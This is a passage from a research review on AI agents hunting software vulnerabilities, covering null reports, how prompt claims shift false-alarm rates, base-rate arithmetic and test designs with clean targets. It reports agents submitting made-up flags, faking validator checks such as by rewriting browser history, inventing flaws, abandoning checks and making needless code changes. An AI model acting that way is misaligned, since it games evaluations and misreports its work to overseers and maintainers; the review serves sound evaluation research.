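In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) had agents search for six known bugs publicly linked to Claude Mythos Preview, in widely used software such as the OpenBSD operating system and the video tool FFmpeg. Each agent received the file that contained the bug and could either report one vulnerability or answer "no_finding". The instructions were to be conservative and to report a flaw "if one is present", so they didn't guarantee that a flaw existed.

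Each of the three models attempted each task three times. One bug appeared in two files, which the scaffold searched in separate runs, so each model's 18 attempts involved 21 runs.

| Model | Runs that reported a flaw | Runs that reported none | Attempts that found the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 5 of 18 |
| Claude Opus | 16 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 18 |

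David and Gervais don't report how often agents chose "no_finding". The third column, calculated from their other figures, gives the maximum for each model, because some of the runs it counts may instead have ended at the budget limit. The Claude model is older than they suggest. They call it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to Claude Opus 4, from 2025.

The agents reported a flaw in 53 of 63 runs, but they found the intended bug in only six and a different bug from the set in one more. Some of the other reports may describe real flaws, since David and Gervais scored the agents only on the known bugs. They found that agents most often failed by committing early to a plausible alternative.

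Giving agents the option to stop clearly isn't always enough. GPT-5 cheated far less in ImpossibleBench when it could ask for human intervention, perhaps because it could see the contradiction that justified stopping. A file with thousands of lines of systems code, by contrast, nearly always contains something suspicious that an agent can report instead of stopping. Stopping also couldn't earn any credit, because every file contained a known bug. David and Gervais recommend adding matched clean files to measure how often the same agents report flaws that aren't there.

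### What a null report should contain

An agent that answered "no_finding" had to summarise why it had found no defensible flaw and leave the list of files and functions empty. It didn't have to say what it had checked, so a user couldn't tell whether it had examined every function or stopped after the first few.

The user needs to know how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose the user starts out 30% sure that a program has a flaw. If a search that catches 80% of flaws finds nothing, this should fall to about 8%. If the agent searched equally well but covered only half the places where a flaw could be, it would catch 40% of flaws, and the user should still be about 20% sure that one exists.

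A useful null report therefore has to define the search precisely, including the software version, the hosts or files in scope, the logins available to the agent and the kinds of flaw the agent looked for. A search for crashes, for example, reveals little about missing permission checks. The report should also list which parts the agent examined, how it tested them and which parts it skipped. The professionals on the university network couldn't open the old Dell server in their browsers, so the accurate entry for that server would have been "not tested".

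The agent should also report unresolved suspicions, since an agent can abandon most of its checks, as Qwen3.8-Flash did in the RedHerring study. For each suspicion, the agent should record whether it ruled the suspicion out (and how), abandoned the check, or never started it. A colleague or another agent could then continue from the open questions without repeating the whole search.

The report should also explain why the search ended, since running out of budget with ten open leads is very different from running out of leads. It should include evidence of how well the agent finds the relevant kind of flaw, such as its results on similar software with known flaws. Users can check much of this account against the scaffold's log of commands. If an agent claims to have tested every page of a website but the log shows requests to only half of them, the null report covers only that half.

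## How being told of a flaw changes verdicts on sound code

A null report is useful only if the agent that wrote it will call sound code sound. Three studies from 2026 examined how statements about code affect whether models do this. In each, models judged the same code several times while researchers changed only the accompanying text, for example by adding that a scanner had found the code vulnerable.

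### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 flawed programs and 20 of 100 sound ones. With a new prompt, it flags 80 of the flawed ones. If it still flags 20 of the sound ones, it has become better at telling flawed programs from sound ones. If it now flags 40 of the sound ones, it may just be more likely to call any program flawed.

Signal detection theory measures the two changes separately. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. If H is the share of flawed programs that the model flags and F is the share of sound programs that it flags, then

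d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a model that flags flawed and sound programs equally often, and rises as the model tells them apart better. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for flagging, and is lower when the model flags more readily. In the example, the share of flawed programs flagged rises from 60% to 80% and the share of sound programs flagged rises from 20% to 40%, which leaves d′ at 1.1 but lowers c from 0.29 to −0.29.

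Prompts often have this second kind of effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models' judgements of texts under prompts meant to make the models more or less ready to give a particular answer. c shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, while d′ did so in only three. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' refusals of unsafe requests.

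A model can be right to flag code more readily after being told of a flaw. If 80% of a set of files are flawed, the odds that any given file is flawed are 16 times higher than if 20% are, so the model should need less evidence to flag one. If a particular file is certain to be flawed, the model should always flag it. The danger is that the model will flag files just as readily when the claim of a flaw is false, or when nobody has made one.

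### Asserting a flaw and asserting safety

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models to judge 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real open-source projects. The models could only read the code. The task was hard because the median file had 707 lines and the median repair changed five lines.

Each model received every file with five different prompts. One was neutral, two weakly suggested that the code might have vulnerabilities or that it was secure, and two stated that a specific type of vulnerability was present or absent. Each cell in the table gives the share of vulnerable files the model flagged, followed by the share of patched files it flagged.

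| Model | Neutral prompt | Flaw asserted | Safety asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% / 96.8% | 98.4% / 97.6% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% / 92.8% | 98.0% / 96.0% | 79.4% / 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% / 95.2% | 98.0% / 97.6% | 53.8% / 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% / 68.4% | 83.4% / 82.0% | 8.5% / 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% / 95.7% | 96.6% / 90.3% | 75.5% / 54.9% |
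| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% / 88.0% | 97.0% / 92.1% | 88.8% / 71.2% |

With the neutral prompt, the models correctly cleared only 3.2% to 31.6% of the patched files. Five of the six already flagged at least 88% of them, so telling those models that a flaw existed could add few false alarms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the clear exception. When the prompt asserted a flaw, its detection rate rose from 68.4% to 83.4%, but the share of patched files it correctly cleared fell from 31.6% to 18.0%. Its d′ was 0 with the neutral prompt and about 0.05 with the assertion, so the extra detections came almost entirely from a lower threshold for reporting a flaw. The weak suggestion of a flaw had the opposite effect, with Haiku flagging only about 43% of both vulnerable and patched files. Perhaps the model interpreted the statement that vulnerabilities might exist as implying that a file might have none.

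Asserting that the code was safe had a much larger effect. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing. Opus 4.5 changed least, and its drop in detections wasn't statistically significant. The gap between the two shares widened for both Claude 4.5 models. For Opus 4.5, this was mostly because both shares fell from near 100%, where there was little room for a gap. Its judgement improved little by comparison, with d′ rising only from 0.54 to 0.66. Sonnet 4.5's judgement may have improved more, since its d′ rose from 0.23 to 0.57.

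### Does a plain request already promise a flaw?

These results fit the idea that a plain request to look for vulnerabilities already works as an existence guarantee. If a model infers from the request that there is reason to suspect a flaw, telling it that one exists adds little, while telling it that the code is safe contradicts that inference and has a large effect.

There are other explanations. Models may have learned from training data in which most code presented for security review was flawed. A 700-line file also gives a model many chances to find something questionable. Since all five prompts asked about vulnerabilities, the experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

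Some of the flagged patched files had other real defects. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 flags that models raised on patched files with the neutral prompt. They judged 181 of them (75%) to be false and the rest to be genuine bugs unrelated to the known vulnerability. For Opus 4.5, 57.5% of the checked flags were genuine. One was a stack overflow in the image software OpenJPEG, which its developers later fixed. If 57.5% of all Opus 4.5's flags were genuine, its false alarm rate on patched files would be about 37% instead of 88%.

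Most of the false flags came from misreading the code. In 40% of them the model missed a check that was in the code, and in 39% it made a false claim about what the code did (some flags had more than one cause). Opus 4.5, for instance, reported an overflow in the image program ImageMagick because it misjudged the order in which C performs a conversion and a multiplication.

Models also often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When they flagged a vulnerable file under the neutral prompt, they pointed to an unrelated issue in 46% (Opus 4.5) to 71% (Haiku) of cases. A benchmark that scored only the verdict would count these as successes.

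### Earlier verdicts, authors and consequences

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight mostly newer models on shorter code. Their main dataset paired 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. When they asked neutrally whether the code was "safe or vulnerable", false-alarm rates ranged from 28% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for LLaMA 4. A plain request therefore doesn't act as a strong promise of a flaw for every model, at least with this wording and with single functions.

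The researchers then added statements about the code. One set said that an earlier automated analysis had marked the function either "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE". The "VULNERABLE" statement comes closer to an existence guarantee than any other in these studies, although a model could still suspect that the analysis was wrong. The table again lists the share of vulnerable functions flagged, then the share of repaired functions flagged.

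| Model | No earlier verdict | Marked vulnerable | Marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% / 63.5% | 89.2% / 83.7% | 61.2% / 51.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2% / 49.4% | 69.2% / 67.6% | 28.3% / 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% / 27.9% | 45.7% / 38.5% | 20.3% / 18.2% |
| LLaMA 4 | 91.3% / 90.8% | 91.0% / 89.8% | 81.7% / 80.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% / 86.0% | 81.1% / 77.7% | 90.3% / 88.5% |

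Sonnet 4.6 is a particularly clear case of a moving threshold. Its d′ stays between 0.25 and 0.27 in all three columns, while c falls from −0.48 to −1.11 when an earlier analysis has marked the code vulnerable. GPT 5.2 instead flagged less code after a "VULNERABLE" verdict. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the explicit label made the model suspicious, but its detections and false alarms fell by similar amounts.

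Statements about the code's author had similar effects, even when they were unrelated to security. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 35% of the repaired functions when the prompt attributed them to a long-standing contributor known for efficient code, and 80% when it attributed them to a newcomer whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. Detection of real vulnerabilities rose by about the same amount, from 39% to 85%.

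A third set of prompts varied the description of the task or its consequences. A warning that a missed vulnerability could cause a serious breach left detection almost unchanged on average, perhaps because models already associate security review with that danger. Detection fell by 25 percentage points when the prompt included a reminder that clearing safe code avoids delays. These results support the idea that a plain request already primes some models to look for vulnerabilities.

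Other wording could still raise that alertness. When the prompt asked models to look for potential violations of secure coding guidelines, detection rose by an average of 16 points over the neutral prompt. DeepSeek V3.1's detections rose from 33% to 65%, and its false alarms from 28% to 64%. Some of this increase may come from asking about guideline violations, since code can break a guideline without being vulnerable.

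Across 48 combinations of model and cue, each percentage-point increase in the detection rate came with a 0.994-point increase in the false alarm rate. Precision, the share of flags that fell on vulnerable functions, mostly stayed between 49% and 55%. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging at random would have given 50%.

This near-perfect match partly reflects how poorly the models could tell the functions apart. A much better model, with a d′ of 3 and an evenly placed threshold, would flag 93% of flawed functions and 7% of sound ones. If its threshold fell as much as Sonnet 4.6's did, it would flag 98% and 19%, gaining few detections but nearly tripling its false alarms.

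### Reasonable caution or bias

A junior author or an earlier warning might be a good reason to look more closely. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models weren't just doing this, because a closer look at sound code should not produce more false alarms. The argument isn't conclusive, since a careful reviewer who couldn't tell from the code alone whether it was sound would also give weight to a credible warning, and would then flag more sound functions as well as more flawed ones.

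The models' explanations are stronger evidence. GPT 5.2 missed nine vulnerabilities with the neutral prompt but flagged the functions when the supposed author was a senior security engineer (another case of GPT 5.2 reacting in reverse). It identified the real flaw in two functions, identified part of it in two more, and gave a clearly wrong reason in the other five. For example, one function could crash on duplicate names, but GPT 5.2 reported a memory error that did not exist. The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have reduced their quality, but that limit wouldn't explain why the model invented a different flaw.

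Cues also mattered more when the code was harder to judge. Earlier verdicts changed detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that required following the program's state or logic, and by 10 points for those with a recognisable pattern. A reasonable reviewer would also rely more on outside information in difficult cases, so this result fits both interpretations.

### When a model can check the claim

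In October 2026, Liu and Gao reported in *Trusting the Tool* an important exception to the pattern of equal shifts. They gave models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The notes covered whether the code performed particular operations, such as checking an index before using it to access memory.

Some of the notes Liu and Gao inserted were false. They added assurances to vulnerable functions that a missing check was present, and warnings to repaired functions that a check was missing or did not protect an operation. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

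| Function and note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False assurances led deepseek-chat to miss vulnerabilities, but false alarms led it to judge more of the repaired functions safe. It typically examined the operation named in the false alarm, found the check that protected it, and rejected the alarm. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it often repeated as fact.

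Liu and Gao then registered a prediction, though not with an outside party, and tested it on seven more models. False assurances again swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. With false assurances, the vulnerability detection rates of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

The difference seems to come mostly from whether a model checks the claims it is given. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate step, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings. Moving verification out of the main prompt later raised its accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66% on new code. A promising change of wording had already failed to replicate.

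An existence guarantee is more like Shahriar and colleagues' general "VULNERABLE" label than like these alarms. It usually gives no location, so a model can't refute it by finding one check. Even if the model clears every operation it examines, the promised flaw could be somewhere else. A false claim about a specific line might therefore do less harm than a vague one about a whole program. Liu and Gao didn't test this directly, because they compared against true notes rather than no notes.

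These effects could be quite different in size in the strongest current models. Four of the six models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025, including Haiku, which provides their clearest example. The two Claude 4.5 models are about a year old, and the newest models in Shahriar and colleagues' study date from early 2026. Liu and Gao tested Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and versions of Qwen3.7 from as late as July 2026, among others, but no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

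More reasoning may not by itself help a model tell vulnerable code from repaired code. In Liu and Gao's study, deepseek-chat without notes flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions and about 27% of the repaired ones. With reasoning switched on, it flagged 78% and about 60%. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5 in both cases, so reasoning mainly made it more likely to flag any function.

### Agents that can run the code

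In all three studies, the models judged code that they could read but not run. An agent that can run the program can test a suspected flaw, which should correct many mistakes. For example, if it reports that an input causes a crash, it can run the program on that input.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) provide a close comparison from ordinary software maintenance in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 bug reports from Python projects and fixed each bug before the agent started. The agent received the outdated report and could run the code. The right response was to leave the program alone, although adding tests or comments was acceptable.

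Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models and compared the results with the share of real bugs those models fixed.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6: needless changes | Sonnet 4.6: real bugs fixed | GPT-5.4 mini: needless changes | GPT-5.4 mini: real bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 72.0% | 39.5% | 60.8% |
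| Edit the code to fix it | 43.5% | 70.0% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 71.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce it, and change nothing if it is absent | 19.5% | 72.5% | 11.5% | 65.5% |

The last instruction greatly reduced needless changes without a measurable loss on real bugs. Running the program gave the agents evidence that made them better at telling buggy code from sound code, whereas Shahriar and colleagues found only shifts in threshold.

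The models sometimes changed the code even when they recognised that the bug had already been fixed. Sonnet 4.6 recognised this in 79.5% of cases with the third instruction and 81.0% with the fourth, but it made needless changes much more often with the third, apparently because nothing in that instruction presented leaving the code alone as a success. More reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini's needless changes.

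The fourth instruction also had a drawback when it was harder to tell whether the code needed work. In 150 tasks, a weaker model had already made an inadequate repair. Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful change in 29.3% of these tasks when it received only the bug report, and in 18.7% with the fourth instruction. The bugs were difficult, and the model fixed only 27.3% of them even without the faulty repair in place. But for incomplete repairs, permission to do nothing seems to have made the agent more passive without making it more accurate.

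A security agent with an existence guarantee has a harder task than these maintenance agents because it is told only that a flaw exists, which gives it no particular behaviour to test. A bug report describes a particular behaviour, and if the agent can't reproduce it, that is fairly strong evidence that the bug is gone.

Running code is still a far better check than collecting more opinions. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search of the encryption library OpenSSL in which more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist. They believed an attacker could learn about encrypted data from differences in how OpenSSL handled altered messages. Another agent compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so there was no difference to exploit. The agents' agreement was weak evidence because they shared a mistaken assumption.

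A test can also be wrong. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a program meant to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation instead of anything the library leaked. The test appeared to confirm the flaw, but it would have given the same result on a sound library.

Running the code can also help when a patched file has other defects. If a tester reruns a crashing input on the patched version, as in CyberGym, and the program still crashes, the agent has found a real defect and not raised a false alarm.

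If a scaffold rejects every claim without a working exploit, falsely promising an agent that a flaw exists should produce fewer false reports than the reading studies suggest. But the RedHerring study found that checking suspicions is slow, so an agent that is readier to suspect sound code could still spend most of its budget disproving its suspicions.

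## Why a high success rate on planted flaws can hide false reports

Every target in the test has a planted flaw, so the success rate measures how often an agent finds flaws that exist but can't measure how often it would report a flaw in a sound target.

Flag checkers make false claims even harder to notice. A checker rejects any string that doesn't match the real flag, and the agent isn't penalized for a wrong guess. A company that receives a false report has no flag to compare it with, and an engineer may spend a day finding out that it is wrong.

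### Flags that agents made up

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source scaffolds for penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission. The scaffolds attacked websites with planted flaws, taken from a set of challenges by the security company XBOW. The main experiments used the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and the researchers read more than 1,500 logs.

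Agents repeatedly submitted flags that weren't real. Eight scaffolds did this according to the paper's introduction, but its detailed count lists six, with 28 cases in total. One scaffold, CHYing, submitted false flags on 9 of 22 challenges.

In one challenge, the homepage contained an encoded string that decoded to "{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}", and three scaffolds submitted it as the flag. In another, an agent sent the website a test message containing a made-up flag, saw the site display it, and mistook it for the real flag. Some errors came from the scaffold, not the model. One scaffold searched the model's output for anything in the format of a flag and ended the run when it found a placeholder, although the model had never presented it as the answer.

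Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, which scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on these challenges, and in GPT-5.2, which scored lower. Neither model is among the best today. The existence guarantee may have contributed, since an agent that knows there is a flag has more reason to believe that a flag-like string is the real flag. The experiment can't confirm this, because every challenge had a flag.

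False claims are also common in runs that succeed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined two unnamed models on capture-the-flag tasks and found incorrect, misleading or unjustified statements in about 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones. That category is broad and could include small, harmless slips. But a run that ends with the right flag gets full marks however many false claims the agent made, and in a real audit some of those claims could end up in the report.

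### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Three quantities determine how many of an agent's reports are true. Let b be the base rate, here the share of items that are really flawed. As before, H is the share of flawed items that the agent flags and F is the share of sound items that it flags. An item could be a program, a function or a host. Then

share of reports that are true = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

Precision is the number of true reports divided by the number of all reports, true and false. Suppose an agent flags 90% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones. If it examines 1,000 items, the numbers of true and false reports depend on the base rate, which is the share of items that are flawed.

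| Base rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. The first row is a typical planted test, in which false reports about sound items are impossible. In the last row, someone who checks the agent's reports in random order would go through about 12 reports for each real flaw.

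When flaws are rare, a better detection rate barely raises the share of reports that are true. If the agent in the last row found every flaw, the share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. If it still found 90% of the flaws but flagged one sound item in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the share would rise to about 90%. A planted test measures the detection rate but can't measure the false alarm rate, which matters far more here.

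*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk by Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, uses a medical test to illustrate the same problem. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and the test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

The share of false reports also depends on whether the agent judges whole projects or single functions. All eight projects that Korda and Evron scanned had at least one reproduced flaw, but only about one function in 445 did. If an agent with the rates in the table judged those functions one by one, about 2% of its reports would be correct, even though every project had a flaw.

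### Planting a secret without planting a flaw

Asking a model to confirm its own findings didn't solve the problem of false reports for XBOW in 2025. Dolan-Gavitt reports that models wrongly confirmed a very high share of false findings, and that letting them run commands wasn't enough to prevent this. In one case, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's.

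XBOW therefore required evidence that non-AI code could check. The most reliable evidence was a planted secret, a long random string placed where an attacker shouldn't be able to reach it. For flaws that let an attacker read files, XBOW put the secret in a file on the server, outside the folder that the website serves. For database injection, it put the secret in the database. For flaws that let an outsider send requests through the server, it put the secret on a separate web server that only the target server could contact. An agent that returned the string had almost certainly broken in, because it couldn't have guessed it.

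A tester can plant a secret, or flag, in a program without planting a flaw. XBOW did this with real software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, without knowing which programs were vulnerable. The agents could therefore recognise success but had no assurance that it was possible, though a request to find a flag might have suggested it was. By the time of the talk, Dolan-Gavitt had reported 174 vulnerabilities to maintainers, and about 650 more findings were waiting.

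A good validator can make up for a low base rate. Suppose it accepts 95% of true reports and 1% of false ones. At a base rate of 1%, the 9 true and 99 false reports in the table shrink to about 8.6 true and 1 false, so about 90% of the accepted reports are true. If the validator accepted 30% of the false reports, only 22% of the accepted reports would be true.

When agents make many attempts, even a small error rate can produce many false reports. XBOW's agents attacked each program 100 times with each of several types of attack. If a validator wrongly accepted one attempt in 1,000, and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one false report on nearly 10% of clean targets. A random secret avoids this problem because an agent has a negligible chance of guessing it.

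### What a flag leaves out

Obtaining a secret proves that the agent gained access to it, but the developers may have intended to allow that access. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the web interfaces of many home storage devices are designed to let users read any file on the device. An agent that retrieves a secret file through such an interface has used a normal feature.

Flags also miss real flaws that don't reveal private information, such as those that let an attacker crash a server or delete someone's data. If a scaffold accepts only flags, its agent can find a serious flaw of this kind and have nothing to submit.

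Testers often can't plant a secret on a real target. A researcher who attacks a company's public website, for instance, usually can't add a file to its server. When there is no planted secret, validators have to check for an effect of the attack. To confirm cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, XBOW's validator opened the address the agent supplied and checked that a particular message appeared on the right site. To confirm a database injection, it replayed two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five, and measured the difference in response time.

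These checks are easier to fool than a check for a random secret. In one case, the agent submitted an address that ran code directly in the validator's browser without using any flaw in the website. In another, XBOW had switched off a browser protection, and the model found that it could pass the check by rewriting the browser's history. A validator that has worked perfectly on planted flaws may never have been tested against such tricks, because an agent that can find the planted flaw has less reason to look for a trick.

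Stricter checks reject more real flaws. To confirm a flaw that lets an attacker read files, a validator could accept a web request that returns the server's password file. It could instead require a program that returns any file the validator specifies, which is much harder to fake, but this stricter check would reject a real flaw that exposes only some files.

Some flaws have no obvious automatic check. Whether one user should be able to open another's invoice, for example, depends on the rules of the business. XBOW handled some of these cases by hand, placing secrets in private profiles and administrator pages, but this requires someone who understands the application and has permission to change it.

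### Exploits that still work after the repair

Bug reports tend to be better when someone has tried to reproduce the problem. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) analysed 68,773 open-source bug reports with clear verdicts. Reports where AI had helped with reproduction and testing had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, after adjusting for several other differences. This would raise a 50% chance of being valid to 69%. People who test their reports may also be more careful in other ways, so testing may not explain all of the difference.

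A reproduction can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) re-examined 102 programs and scripts from an earlier project that used a language model to reproduce publicly known vulnerabilities. Each was supposed to trigger one flaw in a vulnerable version of some software. Chen reran some of them on a version where the developers had fixed the flaw. If the same signal appeared there, it couldn't be evidence of that flaw.

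Chen tested five of the 20 pilot cases on repaired software, and four still produced the claimed signal. These five weren't a random sample. A wider check that included them was conclusive for 30 cases, and the signal persisted in 20. Some of those 20 results may be errors in the check, because a few of the supposedly repaired versions came from outdated package sources that didn't contain the repair.

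But several of the failures are clear. One script was meant to show that a malformed message could crash OpenSSL, the encryption library. It called an OpenSSL function with an empty value instead of sending the message, and that call crashes any version. A comment in the script described this as simulating the vulnerability. Another script treated a Rust program deliberately stopping on an error as proof of a memory flaw.

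The scripts' reports of success and failure were both unreliable. Of the 17 cases in which a script reported triggering the vulnerability, 11 produced the same signal on repaired software. The scripts also failed to report 4 of the 10 signals that disappeared after the repair. In the pilot, an attack on the logging library Log4j appeared to work, but the script reported failure because it was waiting for a file that the attack never created.

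Chen also gave 19 of the programs harmless input, and seven still signalled a vulnerability. Only two cases in the collection passed all three tests, which required matching the known flaw's behaviour, signalling no vulnerability on harmless input and signalling none on repaired software. Many cases hadn't undergone all three tests, so the true number could be higher.

All of this software had an existence guarantee because the flaws were already public. A tester who saw a crash in a version known to be vulnerable would naturally assume that the known flaw had caused it. But the OpenSSL script would have appeared to find the same flaw in a version without it. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained the identifier of a different vulnerability from the one it was supposed to reproduce, and some of these scripts tested the wrong flaw.

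The evidence comes from one collection, so it can't establish how often agents' exploits fail in general, but it does show why CyberGym and BountyBench also run exploits on repaired software. No repaired version exists yet for a newly discovered flaw, but a reviewer can write a repair and rerun the exploit. If the exploit still works, either the repair is inadequate or the agent has misidentified the cause.

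### Flaws created by the test setup

Bajaj and colleagues used this approach for some of the reports in another part of their 2026 study. Their agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. Each report came with an exploit that an agent had run successfully on a local copy of the application, which the agents had set up.

The researchers first had agents filter the reports to keep only those describing flaws that a remote attacker could use, which left about half. People then checked the remaining reports by running the exploits, reading the code and using the applications. They still found many false positives, but the researchers don't give a rate.

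Some of the flaws existed only in the test setup. For example, an agent might overlook a setting that distinguishes a test installation from a real one, and then exploit the difference. Bajaj and colleagues also describe an automated GitHub task that would reveal the passwords for several important applications. The agent could trigger it, but in practice only a developer who already had the organisation's GitHub credentials could.

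An agent that sets up its own target can plant a weakness by accident. XBOW had a similar problem with software from Docker Hub. Agents captured many flags by logging in as an administrator with the default password, so XBOW had to change the passwords before testing. A default password can be a serious weakness on a live server, but here it was present only because the tester hadn't finished the installation.

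Other reports were false because the agent misunderstood what the application was supposed to do. In one case, an outside service had permission to access two users' accounts. The agent reported that one user could now reach the other's data, but the application's rules already allowed both users to see it. Running the exploit couldn't reveal this mistake, because the access worked as the agent had described.

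Testing on the real system can correct such errors. In a Bluetooth device's software, an agent found blank encryption keys and reported a vulnerability. When the researchers asked for proof, it examined traffic from the physical device, discovered that the device never used that code, and withdrew its claim. The traffic wasn't encrypted at all, which might be a separate problem.

### What human reviewers confirm

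The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard comes from the largest published set of human checks. By November 2, 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. This rate is far higher than the 55% to 82% for ARTEMIS on the university network, but the two figures count different things.

The reviewed findings make up only 17% of the candidates, and they aren't a random sample, since reviewers take the most serious ones first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any human triage, so the rest could include many weak guesses. If half of the unreviewed candidates were valid, 57% of all candidates would be valid.

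In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The model had given 6,202 vulnerabilities one of those ratings, and Anthropic multiplied that number by 62.4%, the share that reviewers had upheld of the ratings they checked. Anthropic thus assumed that the reviewed findings were representative. If reviewers had started with the most convincing reports, the estimate would be too high.

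The 94.2% also includes bugs that someone had already reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, found that entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. A duplicate can still describe a real flaw, so it inflates the number of discoveries without making the report false. Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals of reported findings.

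Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. The 94.2% therefore doesn't apply to all the candidates, or to all the reports that maintainers receive.

A 94.2% rate of true reports would be impressive if it held more widely. Suppose one function in 445 is flawed and an agent finds 90% of the flaws. It could flag only about one in 8,000 sound functions and still have 94.2% of its reports be true. An agent that flagged one in ten sound functions would do just as well on a test made up entirely of flawed functions, because the test would contain no sound functions to flag.

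Filtering can produce a high validity rate while discarding real discoveries. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether less advanced models can rediscover flaws that AI has already found, puts each finding through up to three rounds of AI review, with another model making the final decision when there is more than one round. Using the stored reviews, the researchers estimated that the full process rejected 645 findings that would have survived a shorter review of one or two rounds. A separate AI judge found that 70 of these matched a known flaw and another 28 partly matched one, so the extra review discarded at least some real flaws along with the false reports.

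## Building tests that include clean and decoy targets

A test can measure false reports only if some of what the agent examines is sound. Designers can add sound material in several ways, each of which measures something different.

| Design | What it measures | What the agent can still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sound hosts beside weak ones | Whether the agent attacks the right host | The network has a way in |
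| Wholly clean targets | Whether the agent stops and writes a correct null report | Nothing, if other targets in the test are flawed |
| Patched twins | Whether a report depends on the flaw or only on code that resembles it | Nothing, if the agent sees one copy at a time |
| False leads | Whether the agent rejects a convincing but wrong suspicion | Depends on the rest of the target |
| Ranges that defenders repair during the run | Whether the agent notices that a route has closed | There was a way in at the start |

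### Sound hosts beside weak ones

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises capture-the-flag benchmarks for a "presumption of guilt", the assumption that every machine has a flaw. To challenge that assumption, seven of its tasks give the agent several services at once without revealing how many are flawed. (Liu, Huang and colleagues are a different group from the one behind AGENTCYBERRANGE.)

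| Mix | Number of tasks | Flawed services per task | Sound services per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BK | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| BN | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The two secure services are always Gitea, which stores code, and WordPress, which runs websites. Both are fully patched and safely configured. The paper calls each service a "host", though each is a container on its own port.

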